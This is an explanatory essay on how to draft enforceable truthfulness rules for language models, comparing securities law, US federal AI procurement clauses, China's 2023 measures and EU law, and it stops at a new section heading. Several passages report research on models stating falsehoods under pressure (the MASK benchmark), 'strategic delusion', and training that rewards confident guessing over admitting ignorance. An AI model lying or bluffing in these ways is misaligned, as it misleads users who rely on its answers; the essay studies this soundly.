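# How to write an enforceable truthfulness obligation for language models

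## What a truthfulness obligation must decide

A truthfulness obligation is a rule in a law, regulation or contract that holds someone responsible when a language model produces false or misleading statements. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs trained on a very large body of writing to generate text a fragment at a time. People now ask these chatbots about medicines, leases and polling places, and the answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. Courts and legislatures developed the law of fraud, defamation and false advertising with human speakers in mind, and it is unclear how much of it applies to language models.

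Voting information is a fairly good measure of the problem because the right answers are on record. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search products, using questions that voters commonly type into Google. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The products differed a good deal. One in ten of ChatGPT's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in three of Claude's.

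### Why language models produce falsehoods

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the developer adjusts it until the text it generates resembles a large corpus of human writing. Text can resemble true writing and still be false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that errors would follow even if the corpus contained no mistakes. The proof compares generating statements with a task that looks easier, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that generated only valid statements could also be used for sorting, by counting as valid any statement to which it assigns a high probability. So where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, the model must also generate errors, at roughly twice the rate of sorting errors or more.

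A model can't sort true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, and for every right date there are 364 wrong ones that look just as plausible. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training corpus appear exactly once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In May 2025 the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

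Later training removes some of these errors, especially popular misconceptions. But developers tune their models to do well on tests, and most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing improves a model's score. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the human raters whose preferences steer this training also often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, so a model can earn more reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance.

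Whether a model can obey a rule against falsehoods depends on whether declining to answer counts as a failure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. If the proof is right, the realistic aim is to manage and disclose errors. Kalai and his co-authors reject the word "inevitable", because a system that answers a fixed list of checked questions and outputs "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors. The two results are compatible, since Xu's definition counts any departure from the right answer as a failure and Kalai's does not count silence as one. Kalai's definition is more useful to a drafter because a rule can allow a model to decline. But declining can leave voters without information they need, such as where their polling place is. In the voting test, 32% of Spanish-language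 questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, against 14% of the same questions in English.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

People use "truthful" and "honest" interchangeably, but a drafter needs to distinguish them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, and as honest if it believes everything it states. An assessor can check truthfulness by comparing the system's statements with the facts, but checking honesty requires some way to find out what the system believes.

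The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies disinformation, ran its own tests of voting questions. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) records that the chatbot Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, when the correct date was November 3. If the model would give the same wrong date however the question was asked, its answer fails the test of truthfulness but passes the test of honesty. The opposite is also possible. For example, a shop might instruct its chatbot to call a jacket waterproof, and the chatbot might comply even though it consistently answers under neutral questioning that the jacket leaks. If the jacket is in fact waterproof, the sales pitch is true but dishonest.

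A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer can't be tested for it. If Muse Spark had said it was 70% sure of its November 4 answer, the statement about the date would still have been false, but the model could have been perfectly calibrated as long as about 70% of its answers at that confidence level were correct. A calibrated model can be wrong often, but users can estimate how often from its stated confidence.

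Honesty is the hardest of the three to define. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that the usual definition of a lie requires a speaker who does not believe the statement and intends someone else to believe it. They add that researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when nobody can tell what a model assesses as true.

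Researchers can get round this in the laboratory. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first gave each model a task that supplied a reason to state a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement for an employer with something to hide. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They counted a statement that contradicted this belief as a lie. Of the models whose detailed results they reported, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The scores are now of historical interest because newer models have replaced these ones from early 2025. The method still matters because it shows that honesty and accuracy can differ in measurement as well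 as in theory, and that a regulator can infer little about a model's honesty from a developer's evidence of its accuracy.

### Why "the model shall be truthful" is not enough

The simplest clause, "the model shall be truthful", is unenforceable as written. US federal procurement rules have required something close to it since 2025.

First, the clause leaves open which statements count. It presumably excludes a villain's lines in a short story, but it doesn't settle whether an accurate but incomplete answer is a breach. ISD found that 29% of answers to its general English prompts were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Excluding the incomplete or unclear answers lowers that to about 12%. In the other voting test, the error rate falls from 13.9% to 5.9% if only mistakes that could mislead a voter count. In both tests, the same answers would breach the clause more than twice as often under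 the broader reading as under the narrower one.

The clause also doesn't specify who decides whether a statement is true. Any official calendar is enough to check an election date. But well-informed people disagree about how minimum wages affect employment, without either side making an obvious mistake, and whoever decides which answers are "true" has a power that governments and companies will want to influence. Even plain sentences need interpreting before anyone can judge them. Evans and his colleagues give the example of calling Mount Everest the "biggest" mountain in the world, which is true if "biggest" refers to height but false if it refers to volume.

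The obligation must also decide how much a speaker's expressed confidence matters. "The deadline is October 20" and "I think the deadline is October 20, but check with your county" give the same wrong date, but most people would want to treat them differently. Treating them alike would give developers no reason to have their models express doubt, while excusing every hedged error would encourage developers to have their models hedge everything.

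Finally, a truthfulness obligation must specify who pays for a violation, since a model has no money. This could include the developer, which trained the model, and the deployer, which put it into a product, perhaps with its own instructions. A user who steered the model into the falsehood and passed it on may also deserve some of the blame.

### What securities law has to offer

Lawmakers faced a similar problem with the sale of shares to the public. Buyers know less about a company's business than the company does and cannot audit its books, so they rely on what it tells them. After the crash of 1929, Congress regulated those statements through the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Chatbot users also rely on fluent statements they cannot easily check. But lawyers and directors review a company's filing before the public sees it, whereas usually nobody reads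 a chatbot's answer before the user does.

Section 11 of the 1933 Act covers the registration statement, which a company files before offering its shares to the public. govinfo's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* allows a buyer to sue if any part of that document contained an untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable reader would consider when deciding what to do. The buyer may also sue over a half-truth, where the document left out a material fact that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, but they cannot recover if they already knew the truth. The company cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful, though directors and others who signed can if they made a reasonable investigation.

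Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted under the 1934 Act, also forbids untrue statements of material fact and misleading omissions, in much the same words. The text in eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* applies to any person, not only to those behind a particular filing. The main difference comes from *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a private claimant under the rule must prove scienter, a guilty state of mind. Lower courts take scienter to include recklessness as well as knowledge.

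The narrower provision, Section 11, imposes liability without proof of intent, but only for a single document, which the issuer prepares once and has every chance to check. The broader one, Rule 10b-5, covers press releases, interviews and telephone calls, but requires proof of a guilty mind. Chatbot answers are even more varied than the statements Rule 10b-5 covers, and the model that composes them has no mind that a court knows how to examine. Neither provision would therefore suit chatbots if copied whole, because Section 11 relies on someone being able to check every word in advance, and Rule 10b-5 on someone having chosen the words.

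Securities law has also learned to sort statements by kind, and this is probably the more useful inheritance.

- A false fact ("we shipped 10,000 units", when the company shipped 6,000) can bring liability if it is material.
- An honestly held opinion ("we believe our contracts are lawful") does not become actionable merely because it proves mistaken.
- Vague praise ("a world-class team"), which lawyers call puffery, brings no liability, because no reasonable investor relies on it.
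- A prediction ("we expect sales to double"), or forward-looking statement, can earn protection from a safe harbour, a rule that bars liability if stated conditions are met, such as a meaningful warning alongside it.

### The ladder of fault

Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 are near opposite ends of a four-level scale found in most of liability law. One example can illustrate all four levels. A company's chatbot tells a voter that the registration deadline is ten days later than it is, and the voter misses the real deadline.

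Under strict liability, the company is liable for the wrong date whatever precautions it took. Under negligence, it is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by not connecting the chatbot to the election office's current calendar. Securities law also has a negligence rule, but it reverses the burden of proof. Section 12 of the 1933 Act, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Civil Liabilities Arising in Connection with Prospectuses and Communications*, requires the seller of a security to compensate a misled buyer unless the seller proves that it did not know of the falsehood and could not have discovered it with reasonable care.

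Recklessness requires more, for example that the company's own tests showed a third of the chatbot's answers about voting were wrong and it released the chatbot anyway. Knowledge is the highest standard, and requires that the company knew this particular date was false and let the chatbot keep giving it.

The higher the level of fault required, the more evidence the claimant needs about what went on inside the company, and the fewer falsehoods lead to liability. At the highest level, almost nothing a chatbot says by accident would count, because no human knew of the particular sentence before it appeared. The lowest level would cover every falsehood, including errors that no developer could have prevented. Drafters are therefore drawn to some form of negligence standard, and the first full proposal for language models adopted one.

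### A proposal from 2021: avoid negligent falsehoods

Evans and his colleagues published *Truthful AI* the year before ChatGPT appeared, when the best-known language model was GPT-3 and few people relied on what it produced. They expected that reliance to grow and existing law to suit AI systems poorly, since much of it requires an intention to deceive or proof of harm. The law would apply to the people behind an AI system only indirectly, for words they had not chosen.

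They decided that requiring honesty alone would not be enough, for three reasons. First, a developer who wanted a system that could lie without detection might make it so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. Second, a large system might have no identifiable speaker. They compare it to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. She has not lied, but it seems fair to say that the company has. Third, if training rewards a system both for honesty and for some profitable falsehood, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". For example, a sales chatbot that sincerely believed that each of its products was the best on the market would pass any test of honesty.

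A test of truthfulness closes that loophole because it ignores beliefs. The proposal makes two adjustments to the test, because a flat ban on false statements would be unfair. Enforcers do not always know what is false, so the standard applies to statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false". The threshold varies with the subject and with how confident the statement sounds. The system may also have had no way of knowing better, so the standard applies only where an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised the problem. A statement that meets both conditions is a negligent falsehood, regardless of why the system made it.

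The second condition depends on what contemporary AI systems can do. If it depended on the particular system's abilities, a company could excuse its errors by deploying a weak model. One method is to put the same question to comparable systems. Suppose a hat seller's chatbot claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. The claim was negligent if nearly all other systems in the same trade would give a more accurate answer or say that they did not know. The paper acknowledges that this method doesn't work where one system dominates a market, or where all the sellers have the same reason to exaggerate. Its alternative is to have a set of reference models score each statement for accuracy. A statement counts as negligent if both the models and the evaluators score it below a fixed threshold.

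The first method works well for voting questions. When one product is wrong three times as often as another, an evaluator can check, for each error, whether competitors got that question right. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude suggests that many of the errors were avoidable with the technology of October 2026.

The proposal is unfinished as a legal text. It gives no figure for "unacceptably likely", and it uses "negligent" to describe a statement, rather than the conduct of a person or company that failed to take the care it should have. A developer might take every sensible precaution and still have its model produce a negligent falsehood. A court would then have to decide whether the developer is liable anyway, and if it is, the standard is closer to strict liability than its name suggests. Jones and Bergen also worry that definitions that leave out belief and intent make it harder to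 separate random errors from falsehoods that a system produces selectively, when rewards or instructions favour them. Selective falsehoods may well be more dangerous, and Ren's experiments suggest that they can be at least partly detected. Evans and his colleagues would probably not object, since they allow that later standards might take honesty into account. They thought truthfulness was the better place to start, and that still looks right for a rule that outsiders must be able to check.

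Turning the idea into a clause that a court or a contracting officer could apply takes a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones:

1. Does the obligation promise a result (no false statements, or no more than a set rate) or an effort (reasonable care to avoid them)?
2. Which outputs are statements of fact, and what happens to opinions in a system that may not hold any?
3. How vague or promotional must a claim be before it falls outside the rule?
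4. When does a hedge on a particular statement, or a general disclaimer at the foot of the screen, protect the company?
5. If stated confidence is to matter, how will anyone measure whether it matches accuracy?
6. How much more should a confident error cost than a hedged one?
7. Whose knowledge counts, the developer's or the deployer's, and which of them pays?
8. Who proves a breach, with what evidence, and how far does free-speech law allow the state to go?

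## Choosing between a duty of result and a duty of effort

A builder who promises a watertight roof breaks the contract if rain comes in, however carefully the crew worked. A surgeon usually promises only to operate with proper skill, so a patient who fails to recover has no claim unless the surgeon was careless. Lawyers call the builder's promise a duty of result and the surgeon's a duty of effort. In a truthfulness obligation, a company can promise either that its model's answers will be true or that it will take reasonable care to make them true.

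When a contract doesn't make clear which duty it imposes, the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a set of model rules that arbitrators often use, list four things to consider: the wording, the price and other terms, the normal risk of not achieving the result, and how far the other party can influence the result. For a general-purpose chatbot, the last two favour a duty of effort, because a model that answers a wide range of questions will get some of them wrong, and users can make errors more likely by asking vague questions or pasting in unreliable documents. But the deployer of a chatbot that only looks up dates in a county's election calendar could reasonably promise the right date.

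Section 11 of the Securities Act holds a company to a duty of result and its directors only to a duty of effort for the same document. One justification is that the company has more control over the document's accuracy, since it knows its own business and the directors partly depend on what others tell them. Control over a chatbot's answers is more divided, because the developer trains the model but the deployer chooses its instructions and sources.

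Governments have tried both duties of result and duties of effort since 2023, and have tended to weaken the first into the second after companies objected. The US purchasing rules are the clearest example.

### An order that models "shall be truthful"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) quotes its two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is ...". The second, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating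 answers in favour of ideological dogmas.

Read literally, the first principle is a duty of result, with no exception for a developer that took every precaution. But it places the duty on the model, which can't sign a contract or pay damages. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, therefore had to turn the principle into something a vendor could breach. Its December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, did so mainly by requiring documents.

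An agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a channel for reporting answers that violate the principles.

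Depending on the planned use, the agency can also ask, for example, what the developer did to make answers factual, how the system's standing instructions deal with contradictory information, or how the model scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. A vendor that sells a modified version of someone else's model may have to disclose the controls it added.

These documents can show what a vendor did and measured, but not that a particular answer was true. The memo sets no minimum score for models. Agencies must still write compliance with the principles into their contracts, but the memo largely leaves them to decide what compliance means.

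The memo also directs agencies to name the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". Unlike in securities law, "material" here refers to the government's own decision to hire and pay the vendor. The stated purpose is to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation, so a vendor who fixes each reported problem faces little risk from the problem itself.

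Calling the obligation a condition of payment may also help the government use the False Claims Act, which lets it recover triple damages from a company that knowingly misrepresents its compliance with a requirement material to payment. The Act treats reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that this label is relevant to whether a requirement is material but doesn't settle it. A vendor that falsified a benchmark score would be much easier to pursue under the Act than one whose model gave an official a wrong date.

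OMB's memo M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, two years after Vought issued it, unless the OMB director decides otherwise. A drafter who wants a lasting obligation should therefore write the requirements into the contract rather than only refer to the memo.

### From "commercial efforts" to "ensure" and back

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, drafted a standard clause, 552.239-7001, to put the two principles into its contracts. The clause went through three versions in 2026, which differ in a few words that determine who bears the risk of a false answer.

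The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required the contractor to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that the system "is developed and monitored in accordance with" the principles, and then repeated the order's language about truth. This softened the duty twice, because the contractor only had to make efforts, and those efforts concerned how people built and monitored the system, not what it produced. "Commercial efforts" is also an odd phrase, since contracts more often call for "commercially reasonable efforts", which at least lets a reader compare the contractor's efforts with what a sensible company would do.

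The draft also required the contractor to check the system's outputs regularly against verified factual sources, but it excluded "Data Outputs", its term for anything the system generated while performing the contract. The contractor therefore had to check sample answers but not the ones officials received. The exclusion fits the draft's strict limits on human access to government data, but it also means the contractor might never learn about the most important errors, those in the answers given to officials.

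In June, GSA published a revised draft without the word "efforts". Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explained in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors would have to "ensure" compliance, and could no longer excuse a failure by pointing to their AI provider's commercial practices. The revision relaxed many of the March draft's other demands, but it made this one stricter, bringing it close to a duty of result.

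More than 75 comments followed, many of them about control over the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors use or integrate a model that another company trained, and can't change how accurate it is. It added that nobody could feasibly check every output for factual accuracy, and asked for a safe harbour for contractors whose AI provider refuses to cooperate. Palantir, which sells data platforms to agencies, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how a third party's probabilistic system behaves, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

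This objection is strong against a duty to fix the model but weaker against a duty to choose and use it well. A reseller can't retrain a model, but it can test several before offering one, connect it to official sources and decline to sell it for tasks it does badly. The coalition conceded part of this when it proposed limiting such contractors to improvements "at the application layer", meaning the software built around the model.

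Other commenters objected to how the government would detect a breach. Both drafts let it run its own automated tests at any time without disclosing them, though the June draft would require it to reveal its methods if it relied on them to take action against a contractor. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology firms, accepted that publishing the tests would encourage companies to train their models to pass them. But it argued that a company could work hard to comply and still lose the contract because it had interpreted the principles differently from the agency. It asked for a fixed, high-level description of the tests at signing. The Business Software Alliance (2026) wanted widely available evaluation methods and a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts".

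The June draft also required written notice before a termination for breaching the principles, but gave the contractor no minimum period to fix a breach. It capped the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system at a percentage of the contract's value, which each contracting officer would fill in. The coalition suggested allowing 30 or 60 days for fixing breaches and setting a standard cap.

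GSA responded to several of these complaints in the final version, which it released at the end of September. It issued the text as a class deviation, which lets the agency use it before completing a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the central sentence, under which the contractor "must use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity and must acknowledge uncertainty" when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

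"Reasonable efforts" is a vague duty of effort. The clause also requires "best efforts" when a contractor vets its subcontractors, and American courts often treat the two phrases as nearly equivalent. A drafter could make the standard more definite by comparing the contractor's system with similar ones, as Evans and his colleagues do, and requiring a contractor whose system does worse than most to explain why.

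### Is the duty to acknowledge uncertainty stricter?

The second "must" in GSA's sentence appears to start a new obligation, and nothing after it mentions effort. If the agency had written "and acknowledge uncertainty", the contractor would only have to make reasonable efforts to achieve that too. Courts also prefer readings that give every word effect, including the repeated "must". On this reading, a contractor that made reasonable efforts is not in breach if its model gives a false answer, but is in breach if the model fails to acknowledge uncertainty.

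There are good reasons to doubt that GSA meant this. The subject of the second "must" is the contractor, but the model answers the questions. Taken literally, the clause would require the contractor itself to acknowledge uncertainty, perhaps in its documentation. An editing mistake is more likely. In the March draft, the AI system was the subject, and it "must prioritize" accuracy and "must acknowledge uncertainty". GSA seems to have rewritten the beginning of the sentence and kept the old ending. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) paraphrases the clause so that "reasonable efforts" covers both accuracy and uncertainty, which is probably how most readers would understand it.

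Courts tend to interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, here the government, so a court would probably require only reasonable efforts in both halves of the sentence. A contractor can lose that advantage if the ambiguity was obvious and the contractor didn't ask about it before signing. The stricter reading is also plausible enough that a contractor shouldn't ignore it.

The same edit removed the word "truthful". The earlier version required the system to be truthful in responding to factual questions, whereas the new one requires efforts to make it respond to them. The new version still makes accuracy a priority but doesn't specify how much is enough.

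A stricter duty for uncertainty might still be a good idea if a drafter chose it deliberately, because developers have more control over whether a model expresses doubt than over whether it is right. But the trigger in the federal texts, "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory," is poorly chosen because it depends on the state of the evidence, not on how well the model knows it. When Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day, reliable information about the date was complete and consistent, so the duty to acknowledge uncertainty wouldn't have applied. But the evidence on most questions in medicine or economics is incomplete in some respect, so a strict duty would push developers to make their models hedge nearly all of those answers.

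A better trigger would depend on the model's own record. For example, a clause could require the system to signal doubt on any class of questions where its tested error rate exceeds an agreed level. The wrong election date would then need a hedge if the model often got such dates wrong, while a well-supported medical answer could go without one.

### Remedies that don't depend on a breach

The final GSA clause places a fairly weak duty on contractors but gives the government strong powers. The government can still run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can also suspend use of the model "at any time". Both earlier drafts protected contractors more on this point, allowing suspension only until the contractor resolved its performance issues.

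The contractor has seven days to report a material change that degrades the performance or truthfulness of the model's answers. This may be the easiest part of the clause to apply, because it involves comparing the model with an earlier version. A tester can ask both versions the same thousand questions and count the errors, without deciding how truthful a model ought to be. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes a separate duty to report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

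If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor may have to pay the cost of taking the system out of service, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The March draft did not cap this payment.

An agency that dislikes a model's answers can therefore stop using it without proving that anyone broke the clause. The wording of the duty matters mainly when the government wants to terminate for cause and recover money. This arrangement suits a buyer with many alternatives, but it would work poorly in a statute, since members of the public who relied on a false answer get nothing from the government's power to suspend. It also gives officials considerable discretion, and critics of the clause worry that officials could use it to punish answers they dislike for political reasons.

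### Promising a process

The Department of Energy chose a more detailed duty of effort. Its clause, attached to *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), is dated April 2026, and the department's contracting officers have had to use it since May. The clause defines truth-seeking as being "oriented toward" factual, grounded and accurate outputs "with documented limitations". The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote such outputs, including curated data sources, appropriate benchmarks and safeguards against fabricated content.

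This warranty is in a sense a duty of result, but the result the contractor guarantees is that a reasonable process exists. A false answer doesn't breach the warranty by itself, though a run of them may be evidence that the process was poor. To prove a breach, the department would need the contractor's records of what it tested and what it did about the failures. The clause gives the department a way to get them by requiring the contractor to check every year that the system still complies, keep documentation of its accuracy tests and hand it over on request.

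The contractor must also document the system's known limitations, including subjects on which its answers are less reliable, and clearly warn users about them. This replaces the executive order's requirement that the model acknowledge uncertainty in its answers. A department can easily check whether the limitations are documented, but a user who reads a confident wrong answer may never have seen the documentation.

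If the department notifies the contractor of repeated or systemic inaccuracies, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense within an agreed period. If the contractor materially fails to comply with the clause, the department can issue a written notice and set a deadline for a corrective plan. If the contractor misses that deadline, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. Withholding payment is probably the most useful of these remedies because the department doesn't have to prove a loss in court first.

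The letter that accompanies the clause also advises contracting officers to put "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in the description of the work. A threshold is a duty of result that applies to a set of answers rather than to each one. The department's contracts can therefore combine a general promise of a reasonable process with a numerical promise about a particular task.

### China's change of wording

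China made a similar move in just three months in 2023. In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 of the draft required generated content to be true and accurate, and required providers to take measures against false information. Article 7 required them to guarantee that their training data was truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If a system produced content that violated the rules, the provider had three months to prevent it from happening again, for example by retraining the model.

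Seven agencies issued the final *Interim Measures* in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15. Article 4 now requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to increase transparency and improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. Article 7 also requires effective measures to improve the quality of training data. In both articles, the drafters replaced a duty to achieve the result with a duty to work towards it.

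The final text kept a duty of result for a narrower class of content. The draft banned all "false information", while the final version bans "false and harmful information", along with other content that existing laws prohibit. A harmless error about a film's release date would have violated the draft but probably doesn't violate the final rule. Limiting the strict duty to harmful falsehoods is sensible, but the Chinese list also includes content that threatens the state's authority, which a drafter elsewhere would not want to copy.

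Users can complain to the authorities, but the regulator decides whether a provider's measures were effective. Under Article 19, it can require the provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. A private claimant under an effort standard would struggle to get the same information. The final text omits the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and relies instead on penalties in other laws and on orders to correct or suspend the service.

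### Careless speech and European law

The European Union has no general duty of truthfulness for language models. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) proposed one to address "careless speech", by which they mean plausible, helpful and confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each mistake may be too small for anyone to sue over, but they argue that the mistakes add up and can gradually degrade science, education and the shared knowledge on which democratic societies depend.

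"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" examines human rights law and four pieces of EU legislation, and finds only limited duties for particular sectors. Those gaps remain, and the European Commission has since withdrawn one of the four, the proposed AI Liability Directive.

- The **AI Act** requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must declare that level in the instructions. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require documentation and set no standard of accuracy.
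- The **Digital Services Act** requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. Its main concern is content that users post, so a standalone chatbot fits it awkwardly.
- The revised **Product Liability Directive** covers software, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It imposes liability for defects without proof of fault, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property or lost data. Its recitals add that information is not a product. A voter who missed a deadline because of a chatbot would get no compensation under it.
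- The **AI Liability Directive** would have helped claimants obtain evidence and prove causation in claims based on fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also contains an accuracy rule. Personal data must be accurate, and the company that controls it must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The rule starts with a duty of result and ends with a duty of effort, roughly the reverse of GSA's. It covers only information about identifiable people, so it could apply to an invented criminal record but not to an invented side effect of a medicine.

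To fill the gaps, Wachter and her colleagues would oblige providers to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. They draw on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, which require care over truth but don't require a guarantee of it. They also cite a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google didn't have to check its autocomplete suggestions in advance, but had to act once it learned that one was defamatory.

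The proposal is a duty of effort, which is reasonable given the nature of the harm. If the damage comes from millions of small errors, no single answer justifies a lawsuit, and a regulator that examines the provider's methods can do more than a court that examines one conversation. But the proposal doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. A provider that cut its error rate from 10% to 9% could claim to have reduced careless speech. A legislature that adopted the idea would need to add a minimum standard, or at least a comparison with other providers' results.

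### Which promise to ask for

A breach of a duty of result is easy to prove. For example, anyone with the transcript and an official calendar can show that a chatbot gave a wrong date. But the duty is hard to keep, because no developer of a general chatbot can promise that it will never make such an error. A duty of effort is easier to keep, but a breach is harder to prove because the evidence is usually in the company's files. It is probably best to use a duty of result where the difficulty of compliance matters least, and a duty of effort where the difficulty of proof does.

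For individual answers on open-ended subjects, a drafter should require effort and specify what it includes, as the Department of Energy does. Duties wholly within the company's control can be absolute. There is no good reason to promise only "reasonable efforts" to keep test records, disclose known weaknesses or report a decline in accuracy that the company has already found. These duties also produce the evidence needed to prove a lack of effort.

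Where the questions are narrow and the right answers are on record, a drafter can add a duty of result expressed as a maximum error rate. Suppose a contract allows at most 5% wrong answers about voting logistics. The test has to be large enough that chance alone is unlikely to push a model's score far from its true error rate. On 100 questions, a model with a true error rate of 5% will get eight or more wrong about one time in eight. On 1,000 questions, the chance that it gets 80 or more wrong is well below one in a thousand. The contract should therefore fix the number of questions and how the tester will choose them, even if the questions stay secret.

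It should also limit how often the model can decline to answer. Otherwise, a company could meet the 5% limit by having its model refuse every difficult question.

The table compares the wordings on the three points that matter most to a drafter.

| Wording | What it requires | What would count as a breach | Who could prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 (July 2025), through M-26-04 | Truthful answers and acknowledged uncertainty; in practice, documents from the vendor | On its face, any false factual answer; in practice, missing documents or a refusal to correct violations | The agency, from the documents and users' reports |
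| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to develop and monitor the system in line with the principles | Too little effort, by an undefined commercial standard | GSA, from its own tests and the contractor's records |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | To "ensure" compliance with the principles | Failure to comply, however careful the contractor was | GSA, from its own tests, which it must reveal if it acts on them |
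| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy; possibly a strict duty to acknowledge uncertainty | Careless design, training or configuration; on the strict reading, any failure to acknowledge uncertainty where required | GSA, though it can suspend use without proving anything |
| Department of Energy clause, April 2026 | Reasonably designed processes and documented limitations | A poor process, undisclosed known weaknesses or a failure to carry out corrections | The department, from test records it can demand |
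| China's draft measures, April 2023 | True and accurate content | Any false content | The regulator, or anyone who could check the answer and report it |
| China's final measures, July 2023 | Effective measures to improve accuracy, and no "false and harmful" information | Inadequate measures, or a falsehood within the banned class | The regulator, which can demand explanations from the provider |
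| Wachter and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | Steps to reduce careless speech | Failure to take adequate steps, at a level still to be set | Most likely a regulator with access to the provider's methods |

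## Separating false facts from honestly held opinions

A tenant in California asks a chatbot how long her landlord has to return her deposit. The legal limit is 21 days. If the chatbot answers "30 days", it has stated a false fact, which any truthfulness obligation would cover. If it answers "I think it's 30 days", the company can argue that this was only an opinion. Investors and companies had a similar dispute over the words "we believe" for years, until the Supreme Court settled most of it in 2015.

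### The case about "we believe"

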